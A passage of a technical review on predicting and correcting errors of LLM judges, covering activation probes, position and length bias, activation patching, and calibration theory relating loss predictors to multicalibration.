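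As another control, Shaik and colleagues checked whether verdicts varied between runs for reasons unrelated to position. They reran each judge on 100 pairs with the answers in their original order, and no verdicts changed. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge, so the order caused those changes. The identical reruns are unsurprising because the judges always chose the most likely next token. With random sampling, which many deployed systems use, some verdicts would probably change without a swap, and the control does not show whether these would be the same verdicts that change after a swap.

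### How much a flip reveals about an error

When a judge flips, its two verdicts pick opposite answers. On JudgeBench exactly one of them is right, so accuracy on flipping pairs, averaged over both orders, is 50%. Verdicts on the other pairs were only somewhat more accurate, as the first section showed.

Predicting flips helps little in finding errors, as a calculation with round numbers shows. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 400 would flip if the pair's order were swapped. It is right on 49% of those and on 65% of the remaining 600. Then 204 of the flipping verdicts are wrong, and so are 210 of the stable ones. A predictor that identified every flip correctly would rank wrong verdicts above right ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, and just over half of the errors would be among the verdicts it marked as stable. Real flip probes are less accurate than this. An operator can use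 them to choose which pairs to run in both orders, but they cannot replace a check of correctness.

Flips also seem easier to predict than errors. For Llama 8B on JudgeBench, Shaik and colleagues' flip probe had an AUROC of 0.62, while Radharapu and colleagues' error probe had 0.52. The comparison is loose because the prompts and training data differed. One likely reason for the gap in AUROC is that a flip depends only on how the judge responds to two prompts, while an error also depends on facts the judge may not have. Its activations may not show that those facts are missing.

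### Self-knowledge or recognition of hard cases

A successful probe may have detected something specific to the judge, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact, or it may have learned to recognize hard cases. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how easily the two can be confused. If a benchmark mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ended, and the model gets only the past questions right, a probe could predict its errors by detecting "2025" in the question. The paper's remedy is to train a second classifier on visible features such as dates, topic and length, and to count only the probe's improvement over that classifier.

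*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that ten features of a generated answer's text predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did when both were transferred to new data. Shaik and colleagues' baseline includes answer length and the judge's confidence, but they acknowledge that it does not cover every measure of difficulty.

In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara (2026) built an error predictor that had no access to the judge's activations or probabilities. Two large open models rated the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences on a six-level scale for language learners. A rating counted as overturned if it differed from a human expert's, and there were two experts, A and B.

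Ehara's predictor uses a small separate language model to turn each sentence into a point in a high-dimensional space. It then draws a line between the average positions of the sentences at the two difficulty levels the judge used most often. Sentences should fall along this line roughly in order of their ratings. If the judge rated a sentence as hard but it lies among sentences rated as easy, the predictor flags it.

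For expert A, the predictor's AUROC was 0.606 with one judge and 0.593 with the other, compared with 0.561 and 0.567 for the judge's own probability. For expert B, the predictor did slightly worse than the judge's own probability, at 0.547 and 0.537 compared with 0.558 and 0.539. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the cases flagged first, was higher for the predictor in all four comparisons. A variant that used all the difficulty levels to draw the line did worse than guessing, so the method is sensitive to details.

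This predictor uses only the sentences and the ratings, so its predictions cannot come from the judge's self-knowledge. Its performance shows that an external predictor can match the judge's own probabilities on this task. But all of these AUROCs are low, and Ehara did not test a probe on the judge's activations, which might have done better.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing different models on the same question. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and recorded a yes or no each time. If models have self-knowledge, a model that says yes to a question should be more likely to succeed on it than one that says no. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 when differences in confidence carry no information about differences in performance. The correlation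 was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.

Even these small correlations may not come from self-knowledge. If a weak model always answers that it can't solve a problem and a strong model always answers that it can, the two will look well calibrated when compared, though neither has assessed any particular problem. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except one of mathematics problems. On that benchmark, models trained for reasoning had often solved the problem before answering whether they could. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one model not trained for reasoning, and it was not significant in pairs of two reasoning models.

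Most of the information in a model's confidence was therefore common to all the models. The group's average confidence usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the group's average had an AUROC of 0.75 and Haiku's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.62, even though Moran and Whiting asked Haiku 20 times.

These results concern what models state, and their activations may hold more information. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training two probes to predict a model's success on a question. One uses the model's own activations as it reads the question, and the other uses a different model's activations on the same question. If the two probes predict equally well, the first probe's accuracy can be explained without the model having self-knowledge.

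On full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs of one model's success also predicted the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On two factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a model's own activations raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. In mathematics they gave no advantage. The factual advantage appeared only after the early layers and grew with depth, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has recalled the fact.

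This test puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On questions where the models disagree, the target model fails whenever the other model succeeds, so the outside probe's best evidence, signs that the other model will succeed, can lead it to the wrong prediction. The measured gap may therefore overstate how much a model's own activations add. But this evidence can mislead the probe only if activations carry some information specific to the model they come from.

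Kadavath and colleagues had already found a small effect of this kind. They compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's estimates averaged 0.46 to 0.48 on the questions it got right and 0.41 on those the other got right.

A stricter control keeps the model and the question the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed a small model as it worked through logic puzzles. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and cases where the model had already stated an answer were excluded. It predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. On a second set of puzzles, however, those probabilities combined with simple facts about each puzzle did about as well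 as the probe.

Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, so difficulty was identical within each pair. The probe gave the right attempt a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected something other than difficulty. But a separate language model, fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well, so the useful signal was largely available from the text alone. On school mathematics problems, the same comparison was inconclusive.

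These findings suggest that much of a judge probe's success could come from the difficulty of the cases and from the judge's written reasoning. Neither Radharapu and colleagues nor Shaik and colleagues compared their probes with one that reads a second model's activations on the same material, so it is unknown how much, if anything, self-knowledge contributes. If a second model's activations work as well, a developer can build an error predictor for a judge whose activations are unavailable. Otherwise, each judge needs its own probe, and the developer may have to retrain it whenever the judge changes.

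### Information the judge may not use

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the judge may not use it. For example, the activations might encode that two answers are almost equally long. If the judge tends to flip on such pairs, a probe can predict flips from length alone, even if the judge doesn't represent the risk of a flip or adjust its verdict for it.

Showing that the judge uses the information requires an intervention, such as changing the activations along the direction the probe reads and checking whether the verdict changes as expected. Kirin tried several ways of using the probe's signal to improve the model's answers, including this kind of steering, and none worked, though a different intervention might have. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) does not settle whether judges use the preference information that probes can recover from them, which is the subject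 of the next section.

Whether the judge uses the information in its activations matters if it is supposed to report its own doubts, but not for flagging doubtful verdicts. Moran and Whiting found that simple features of the text a model wrote before stating its confidence, such as counts of hedging words, sometimes predicted success better than the stated confidence. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, while a classifier using these features and the question's text reached 0.79. Unlike the model, the classifier had learned from labelled outcomes.

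Training can make a model's stated confidence reflect more of this information. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question several times, converted the consistency of the answers into a probability of being correct, and trained the models to state that probability. On school mathematics problems, the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The model became better at reporting its reliability, while its accuracy across the training subjects barely changed.

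Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task did not reliably improve the other in either direction, though it should have if both drew on a single internal estimate of reliability. Broader gains came only from training on both tasks together.

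## When a judge's activations hold a better answer than its verdict

The probes in the previous section estimated the chance that a verdict was wrong or would flip. Researchers can also train a probe to pick the better answer, and its output can be used to predict the judge's errors. If the judge picks answer A and the probe gives answer B a 0.8 probability of being better, the estimated chance that people will overturn the verdict is 0.8.

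When a judge is wrong, its activations may lack the information needed for the right verdict, or they may contain it even though the verdict doesn't reflect it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, try to tell these cases apart by testing 64 open-weight evaluators on 14 published datasets. They count a verdict as overturned if it conflicts with the dataset's human label. Most of the results come from the 50 evaluators that are generative judges, which write a verdict.

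### A benchmark designed to mislead judges

The main test uses the 319 adversarial pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction, and the other doesn't but often looks better. For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The right answer is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula but never applies it.

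For the largest group of pairs, a weak model answered the instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered a similar but different one. Zeng and colleagues then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts agreed on 57 of 60 sampled pairs, so the right answer rarely depends on taste.

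This filter kept the pairs that ChatGPT judged incorrectly, and other judges that favor long, polished answers will also tend to get them wrong. The filter also helps explain why always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges agreed with the human labels on 48.3% of these pairs when they saw each pair in one order. Averaging over both orders lowered this to 45.6%. A judge that chooses by position is right about half the time, so position bias had pulled accuracy towards 50% and hidden some of the effect of length bias. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easier pairs, so 45.6% is a poor measure of their usual performance.

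### What the probe recovers

Each layer of a language model reads from a running list of activations, called the residual stream, and adds to it. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, which gives an estimated verdict for every layer. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained one probe to combine these estimates, which for a 40-layer judge means learning 41 numbers. A second probe compressed the residual stream to 48 numbers and learned a weight for each. Both probes used activations from the judge seeing the answers in both orders, and were tested on pairs they had not been trained on.

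On the adversarial pairs, the lens probe was right 75.8% of the time and the residual-stream probe 84.6%. Several controls address the possibility that the probes learned from the labels that shorter answers win.

In the main check, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed surface features from the activations. They measured nine features, including length, position and formatting, and used regression to subtract the part of the activations that these features could predict. A residual-stream probe trained on the remainder scored 0.686. The same procedure with shuffled labels scored 0.507, so overfitting does not explain the 0.686. In a separate check on a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482.

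The probe's lead over guessing therefore fell from 0.346 to 0.186, which means nearly half of it depended on surface features. The remaining lead could overstate the contribution of content, because the regression can miss surface cues that nobody measured. It could also understate it, because the short answer in these pairs is usually the one that follows the instruction, and removing length may remove some legitimate information about quality.

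Training a probe only on ordinary pairs also stops it from learning that the shorter answer usually wins in LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, training probes on LLMBar's non-adversarial pairs and testing them on the adversarial ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, both the probes and the prompted verdicts did worse on the adversarial pairs, but the probes' performance fell less on all but one group of them.

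### Whether the output scores already contain the answer

The gap between a probe and a verdict can sometimes be narrowed using only the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887. That difference was on the "yes" side of the threshold for every conclusion, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

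They call this fault miscalibration. They distinguish it from concealment, where a probe succeeds but the output scores rank cases no better than chance, and from absence, where neither the probe nor the scores work. *Inside-Out* (2025) similarly defines hidden knowledge by comparing scores that use a model's internal computations with scores that use only its output probabilities.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the result on LLMBar. In a pairwise comparison, it would appear as a constant preference for the first or second answer, which averaging over both orders cancels. The averaged verdicts were still less accurate than chance, so the output scores favoured the wrong answers, which is closer to concealment than to a misplaced threshold.

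### Finding where the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on the activations of 41 judges, using activation patching, to find where the verdict forms.

1. The judge compares answers X and Y, with X first, and picks the first answer.
2. The judge sees the same answers with Y first. If it still prefers X, it now picks the second answer.
3. The researchers run the original order again, but at one layer they replace the activations at the position where the verdict is about to appear with those from the swapped run.
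4. The remaining layers run as usual. If the verdict changes from "first" to "second", the copied activations were enough to change it.

Patching too early should have little effect, because later layers can still read the original answers from other positions in the text. For each judge, the researchers tried patching at ten depths and recorded the earliest that changed the verdict on most test pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the network. The logit lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 91%. In a 40-layer judge, these would be around layers 23 and 36. The patching depth was earlier than the lens depth in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

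These depths are approximate, since each judge had only 8 to 12 test pairs. The gap between them is plausible because later layers can use information in a middle layer that the final output step can't yet decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar pattern in vision models that count objects. Patching middle-layer activations changed the count, even though probes recovered little about it from those layers.

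Patching shows where a verdict is determined, regardless of whether the verdict is right. If a judge prefers X only because X is longer, patching will still locate where that verdict is determined.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the judgement forms before the output stage. They copied activations from a prompt that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 into one that asked for a label such as yes or no. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the label in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it changed the label in 97% of cases on a sentence-similarity task but in under 1% on a task with three possible labels. They conclude that a shared judgement passes through output stages that differ in reliability. However, a failed transfer could also mean that the judgement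 itself depends on the format.

### Removing position and length bias

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the parts of each judge that carry its biases. They focused on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Switching off the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. When they chose the heads on one benchmark and switched them off on others, the bias fell by 51%.

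Choosing heads requires interventions. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, ranks components by how much they add directly to the output scores. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of removing each component, because 82% of that effect passed through other components first.

To correct for length bias, the researchers found a direction *u* in the judges' activations that tracks answer length. They then replaced the activations *h* with *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*, which removes the part of *h* along *u*. The measured bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection. But agreement with human labels did not improve, even though a probe could still pick out the better answer from the judges' activations.

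*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports related results for seven types of scoring bias. Steering activations along bias directions changed the scores of three open judges, and controls with random directions ruled out the explanation that any disturbance to the network would have the same effect. The bias directions also helped predict when judges would do worse on three benchmarks that weren't used to find them, so they may be useful for predicting errors.

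### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to confuse. The probe results support the first, that a probe can decode the human preference from a judge's activations. The interventions support the second, that changing the activations can change the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram do not claim to have shown the third, that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict.

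Even if a probe can decode a better answer from a judge's activations and patching them changes the verdict, the judge may not use the decoded information, because the two methods may pick out different parts of the activations. Across judges, the depth at which patching first worked was almost uncorrelated with the probe's gain (0.06). The decoded information may also be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

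*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of a Gemma model into separate features and found that the features a true/false probe relied on overlapped by about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Removing features in both sets changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

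Without evidence of use, a successful probe doesn't show that the judge "knew" the right answer and gave another.

### When reading activations helps

The size of the gain varies greatly between benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram predict it with a surface-confound score, which is the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the answers. A score near 0.5 means length doesn't help predict which answer people prefer. The table gives this score, followed by the average accuracy of the 50 judges' verdicts and of the two probes.

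| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
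| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beat the one-order verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 0.117 on average. Part of this gain comes from seeing both orders, which doesn't require a probe. Compared with the order-averaged verdict, the average gain was 0.07, mostly from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On Chatbot Arena, which contains ordinary user preferences, the gain was 0.01. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the lens probe did slightly worse than the averaged verdict.

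The surface-confound score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict. The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when the researchers left out any one benchmark. Their rule of thumb is to read activations when the score is at least about 0.75 and to average over both orders otherwise.

However, this correlation doesn't show that the probe recovers the judge's hidden assessment of quality, because a probe that had learned only length would produce much the same pattern. The score measures how much a classifier can gain from length, and the probe in this comparison could learn length. The length-only classifier's lead over the one-order verdict, calculated from the table, has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the score. The results with surface features removed are better evidence, but they are modest on RewardBench 2. The nine surface features alone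 predicted 98% of the labels there, and a probe trained without them beat its shuffled-label control by 0.086.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested a case in which they expected no gain. In two datasets of answers in Indian languages, judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, so they couldn't favour an answer for being longer or coming first. As predicted, the probe did no better than the judge's score. But the judges' scores had correlations of just −0.006 and 0.013 with human scores, and the probe's had 0.017 and −0.053. Information about human scores was largely absent from both, so this is a weak test of whether surface cues explain the gains elsewhere. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that Lai and colleagues had earlier improved rubric scores by combining several layers. They suggest that reading activations helps whenever the output stage introduces the error, and that surface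 cues are only one cause of such errors.

### Abstaining on the probe's confidence

A judge can abstain when the margin between its output scores is small, or when the probe's probability is close to 0.5. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared these rules by plotting accuracy on accepted cases against coverage and measuring the area under the curve. On LLMBar, the area was 0.822 for the probe and 0.431 for the verdict's margin. A random ranking would give an area equal to overall accuracy, which is 0.456 for the order-averaged verdict. The margin therefore ranked errors slightly worse than chance, and keeping only the judge's most confident verdicts would tend to lower accuracy.

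Most of the 0.39 difference, though, comes from the probe's answers being more accurate, rather than from its confidence being a better guide to which answers are wrong. The lens probe's overall accuracy is 0.30 higher than the averaged verdict's. Ranking by confidence adds about 0.06 to the probe's accuracy (between 0.02 and 0.09 across the eight benchmarks), and ranking by margin lowers the verdict's accuracy by about 0.03.

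The probe's advantage also disappears where surface cues are weak. On JudgeBench, the area was 0.555 for the probe and 0.567 for the margin, and on HH-RLHF it was 0.592 and 0.622. When Mukherjee and Sitaram required at least 90% accuracy, a system using the probe decided every case on RewardBench 2 and 88% on the easy RewardBench set, but sent every case on the harder, more subjective benchmarks to people.

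When the probe puts a verdict's chance of being right below 50%, an operator could reverse the verdict instead of abstaining, which the next section discusses. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried something similar, labeling training data with the probe's choices instead of the judge's verdicts. A small model trained on a judge's verdicts on LLMBar scored 0.463 on 80 test pairs. It scored 0.787 when trained on the probe's labels and 0.825 when trained on human ones.

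### Why the probe needs human labels

The probe predicts where people will disagree with the judge, but the judge does not make this prediction by itself. Its activations contain many kinds of information, and training on human labels determines which of it the probe uses. Calling this "self"-prediction is therefore misleading, because people supply the standard of correctness.

The probe may also learn something new from the labels. With 256 labels, light fine-tuning raised the accuracy of four judges on LLMBar from 0.437 to 0.881, while the lens probe reached 0.774. Fine-tuning changes the judge, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the judge had the right answer beforehand. A probe leaves the judge unchanged, but it could combine general features of the text into a judgement that the judge never made. A probe on a second model's activations, the control described in the previous section,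 would help test whether it does.

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on 49 judges and applied it to the remaining one without using any of that judge's labels. On LLMBar, the probe beat the new judge's verdicts by 0.08 on average, so some of the signal is common to different judges. Transfer between benchmarks was much worse. A probe trained on LLMBar was 0.29 less accurate when applied to RewardBench 2, and probes trained on seven benchmarks beat the verdict on the eighth in only one of eight cases. An operator therefore needs labels from cases similar to those the judge will see.

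Some methods reduce the need for labels. Feldhus and colleagues found a judgement direction without training on human ratings, and on most tasks it came close to a supervised probe, although the prompts used to find it came from labelled datasets. Maiya and colleagues ended each prompt once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", took the difference between the resulting activations, and found the direction in which these differences varied most. This method used no labels, and it agreed with people more closely than prompted verdicts did in nearly every model they tested. The directions found on different datasets were also similar, apart from their sign. The sign has to be set using outside information, such as a few labelled pairs, because the method doesn't show which end of the direction stands for the better answer.

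## Why a predictable error is a correctable error

When a judge must choose between two answers, with no ties allowed, and a calibrated predictor gives its verdict more than a 50% chance of being overturned, the operator can do better by reversing the verdict than by abstaining. Suppose the predictor gives each of 100 verdicts a 70% chance of being overturned. About 70 will be overturned if the operator leaves them alone, but only about 30 if the operator reverses them all.

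In this section, a verdict is overturned when it conflicts with the label the operator treats as the standard, which could come from a human majority, a stronger judge or a test. The argument works for any of these sources, provided the label has only two possible values.

### The one-half rule

If a verdict has a risk *r* of being overturned, the opposite verdict has a risk of 1 − *r*. A judge that used all of the predictor's information would therefore never give a verdict with a risk above one half.

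Real judges break this rule. For example, reversing every order-averaged verdict on LLMBar's adversarial pairs would have raised accuracy from 45.6% to 54.4%, but an operator would need a way to recognise such pairs.

The rule also needs exactly two options. Suppose a judge scores an answer 7 out of 10, and the label has a 40% chance of being 7, a 30% chance of being 6 and a 30% chance of being 8. The verdict has a risk of 0.6, but every other score has a risk of at least 0.7. With *k* options, the best verdict can have a risk of up to 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.9 for ten scores.

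If the judge may abstain, the threshold for reversing a verdict goes up. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's 1970 rule, the standard one for two options. If an error carries a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of *c*, with *c* below 0.5, the operator should keep a verdict whose risk is below *c*, reverse one whose risk is above 1 − *c*, and abstain in between. With *c* = 0.2, the operator should abstain on a verdict with a risk of 0.7, because reversing it would leave a risk of 0.3, and so an expected loss of 0.3 instead of 0.2.

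The one-half rule catches only errors large enough to change the verdict. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when 0.6 would be right, it should still pick A. But an operator who uses the 0.9 to decide when to abstain will accept verdicts much riskier than they look. A more general result covers errors that leave the verdict unchanged.

### What a loss predictor has to beat

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) asked when a separate predictor can forecast a model's losses better than the model's own probabilities do. The model gives a probability *p* that an outcome *y* will be 1 rather than 0. For a pairwise judge, *y* is 1 if the label favours answer A and 0 if it favours B.

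The loss measures how poorly the stated probability matched the outcome. Gollakota and colleagues mainly consider proper losses, for which the expected loss is lowest when the model states the true probability. One example is the squared loss (*y* − *p*)², which is the Brier score for a single case. A loss predictor estimates the loss on each case without seeing the label.

The baseline is the model's self-estimate, the loss it should expect if its own probability is right. For squared loss this is

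*H*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

A judge that gives answer A a probability of 0.7 therefore has a self-estimate of 0.21. It needs no training, because anyone who has *p* can calculate it. Rabanser and Papernot count wrong verdicts instead, so their self-estimate is the chance of error described in the first section, the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Their self-estimate cannot exceed one half, so a predicted risk above one half must use information other than the judge's stated probability.

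A loss predictor's advantage is how much it improves on the self-estimate. If ℓ is the actual loss and *f* is the predictor's estimate, the advantage is

E[(ℓ − *H*(*p*))²] − E[(ℓ − *f*)²],

where E is the average over cases. The squares here measure errors in predicting the loss, and they would appear even if the loss itself were not a squared error.

Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for a loss predictor. A prediction-only loss predictor receives only the model's prediction, *p*. An input-aware one also receives the model's input. A representation-aware one also receives a processed form of that input, which may be internal, such as the model's own activations, or external, such as another model's activations or an expert's notes. Internal representations add no information in principle, because a powerful enough loss predictor could run the model itself, but they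 can still help a small predictor, such as a probe. External representations may contain facts that the model didn't have.

### A judge that always gives 0.7

Suppose a judge compares a new model's answers (A) with an old model's answers (B). Half of the questions are about mathematics, where people prefer the new model's answer 90% of the time. The other half are about writing, where they prefer it 50% of the time. The judge gives A a 0.7 probability of being preferred on every question.

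The judge is calibrated, since people prefer A in 70% of all cases. Its average squared loss is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13 in mathematics and 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29 in writing. The self-estimate equals the overall average of 0.21, but it is too high for mathematics and too low for writing.

A loss predictor that is given the subject would predict 0.13 for mathematics and 0.29 for writing. Both predictions differ from the self-estimate by 0.08, so the advantage is 0.08² = 0.0064. But a developer could use the same information to correct the judge's probabilities.

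| | Mathematics | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance that people prefer A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Original probability | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Original self-estimate | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Original squared loss | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Corrected probability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Corrected self-estimate | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Corrected squared loss | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

After the correction, a predictor that sees only the subject and the judge's probability has no advantage over the self-estimate. The best it can do is give the average loss for each subject, which the self-estimate already does.

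The correction helps the judge decide when to abstain, but it does not make the verdicts more accurate, because answer A was already the better choice for mathematics questions and neither answer is better for writing questions. Under a 90% agreement target, the original judge has to abstain on everything, because it has the same confidence in every case and people agree with only 70% of its verdicts. The corrected judge can give verdicts on all the mathematics questions, so its coverage is 50%.

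### From advantage to miscalibration

The judge in the example is calibrated on average but not within each subject. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but not for a small group with a certain medical history. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration to rule out such failures by requiring calibration within every group that a chosen class of tests can identify.

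In Gollakota and colleagues' version, a test *c* assigns each case a number from −1 to 1, and the size of a violation is |E[(*y* − *p*)*c*]|. In the example, the judge's probability is 0.2 too low in mathematics and 0.2 too high in writing, so a test that assigns 1 to mathematics and −1 to writing gives a violation of 0.2.

A short proof shows that a loss predictor with advantage α always reveals a violation of at least α/2. Let *e* = ℓ − *H*(*p*) be the error in the self-estimate, and let *d* = *f* − *H*(*p*) be the difference between the loss predictor's estimate and the self-estimate. The loss predictor's error is then *e* − *d*, so

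α = E[*e*²] − E[(*e* − *d*)²] = 2E[*ed*] − E[*d*²] ≤ 2E[*ed*].

Therefore E[*ed*] is at least α/2. For squared loss, *y*² = *y* because *y* is 0 or 1, and this gives

*e* = (*y* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*p*)(*y* − *p*).

Substituting this into E[*ed*] gives

E[(*y* − *p*) × *d*(1 − 2*p*)] ≥ α/2.

The left side is the violation found by the test *c* = *d*(1 − 2*p*). In the example, this test equals 0.032 in mathematics and −0.032 in writing, and finds a violation of 0.0064. The proof guarantees only half of that, 0.0032. For other proper losses, the slope of *H* at *p* replaces 1 − 2*p*.

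The converse also holds. If a test of the form *d*(1 − 2*p*) finds a violation of β, adding β*d* to the self-estimate produces a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². Gollakota and colleagues combine the two directions in their main theorem:

½ × (largest advantage in *F*) ≤ (largest violation in *C*) ≤ √(largest advantage in *F*′).

Here *F* is a class of loss predictors, and *C* is the set of tests built from them as in the proof. *F*′ contains *F* and also weighted combinations of each predictor with the self-estimate. If *F* contains only the predictor from the example, the three quantities are 0.0032, 0.0064 and 0.08. The theorem is therefore only a rough guide to the size of a violation, but if there are no violations in *C*, no predictor in *F* has an advantage.

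The failure a predictor reveals depends on what information it can use. An advantage based on *p* alone reveals a failure of ordinary calibration, and one based on the input reveals a failure of multicalibration. A predictor that uses the model's representation reveals failures of a stronger condition, whose tests can also use the representation.

A developer can audit a judge by training an ordinary regression model to predict the judge's losses. If the model's predictions are more accurate than the judge's own estimates, the cases where the two differ show where the judge needs correcting.

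It also applies to networks with two output heads, one for the prediction and one for its loss. If the loss head ends training with a large advantage, the prediction head has not used all the usable information. Gollakota and colleagues point out that the loss head may still help during training by revealing regions where the predictions are poorly calibrated.

### How many corrections a stack can make

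Suppose a test *c* finds a violation of size α, with its sign chosen so that E[(*y* − *p*)*c*] = α. The correction replaces *p* with *p* + α*c*, and moves any result outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Before that last step, the average squared loss falls by

2αE[(*y* − *p*)*c*] − α²E[*c*²] ≥ 2α² − α² = α².

Moving results back into range can only reduce the loss further. In the example, the correction adds 0.2 in mathematics and subtracts 0.2 in writing. The loss falls by 0.2² = 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.17.

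This inequality limits how many useful corrections a stack can make. That limit is this report's inference from Gollakota and colleagues' result, not one of their theorems. The average squared loss starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. If each layer corrects a violation of at least α, the stack can have at most 1/α² such layers. For violations of at least 0.1, the maximum is 100 layers.

The actual limit is often much lower. The judge in the example starts with a loss of 0.21, and no correction based on the subject alone can bring it below 0.17. This leaves room for at most four corrections of 0.1.

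For a fixed class of tests, the process must end with no violation larger than α. Layers added after that can only make smaller corrections, or changes that don't reduce the squared loss, unless they use new information, which may reveal violations that the earlier tests missed. Even then, the total number of corrections of size α is at most 1/α² as long as the cases and the standard stay the same. If the operator switches the standard from majority preference to expert review, the loss may jump and the count starts again.

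The limit is less restrictive for rare groups. If a group makes up 1% of cases and the judge's probabilities there are 0.2 too high, correcting them lowers the overall squared loss by only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, so a judge could have many such faults. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same squared-loss argument to limit the number of updates in their algorithms, and the limit rises as the smallest group shrinks.

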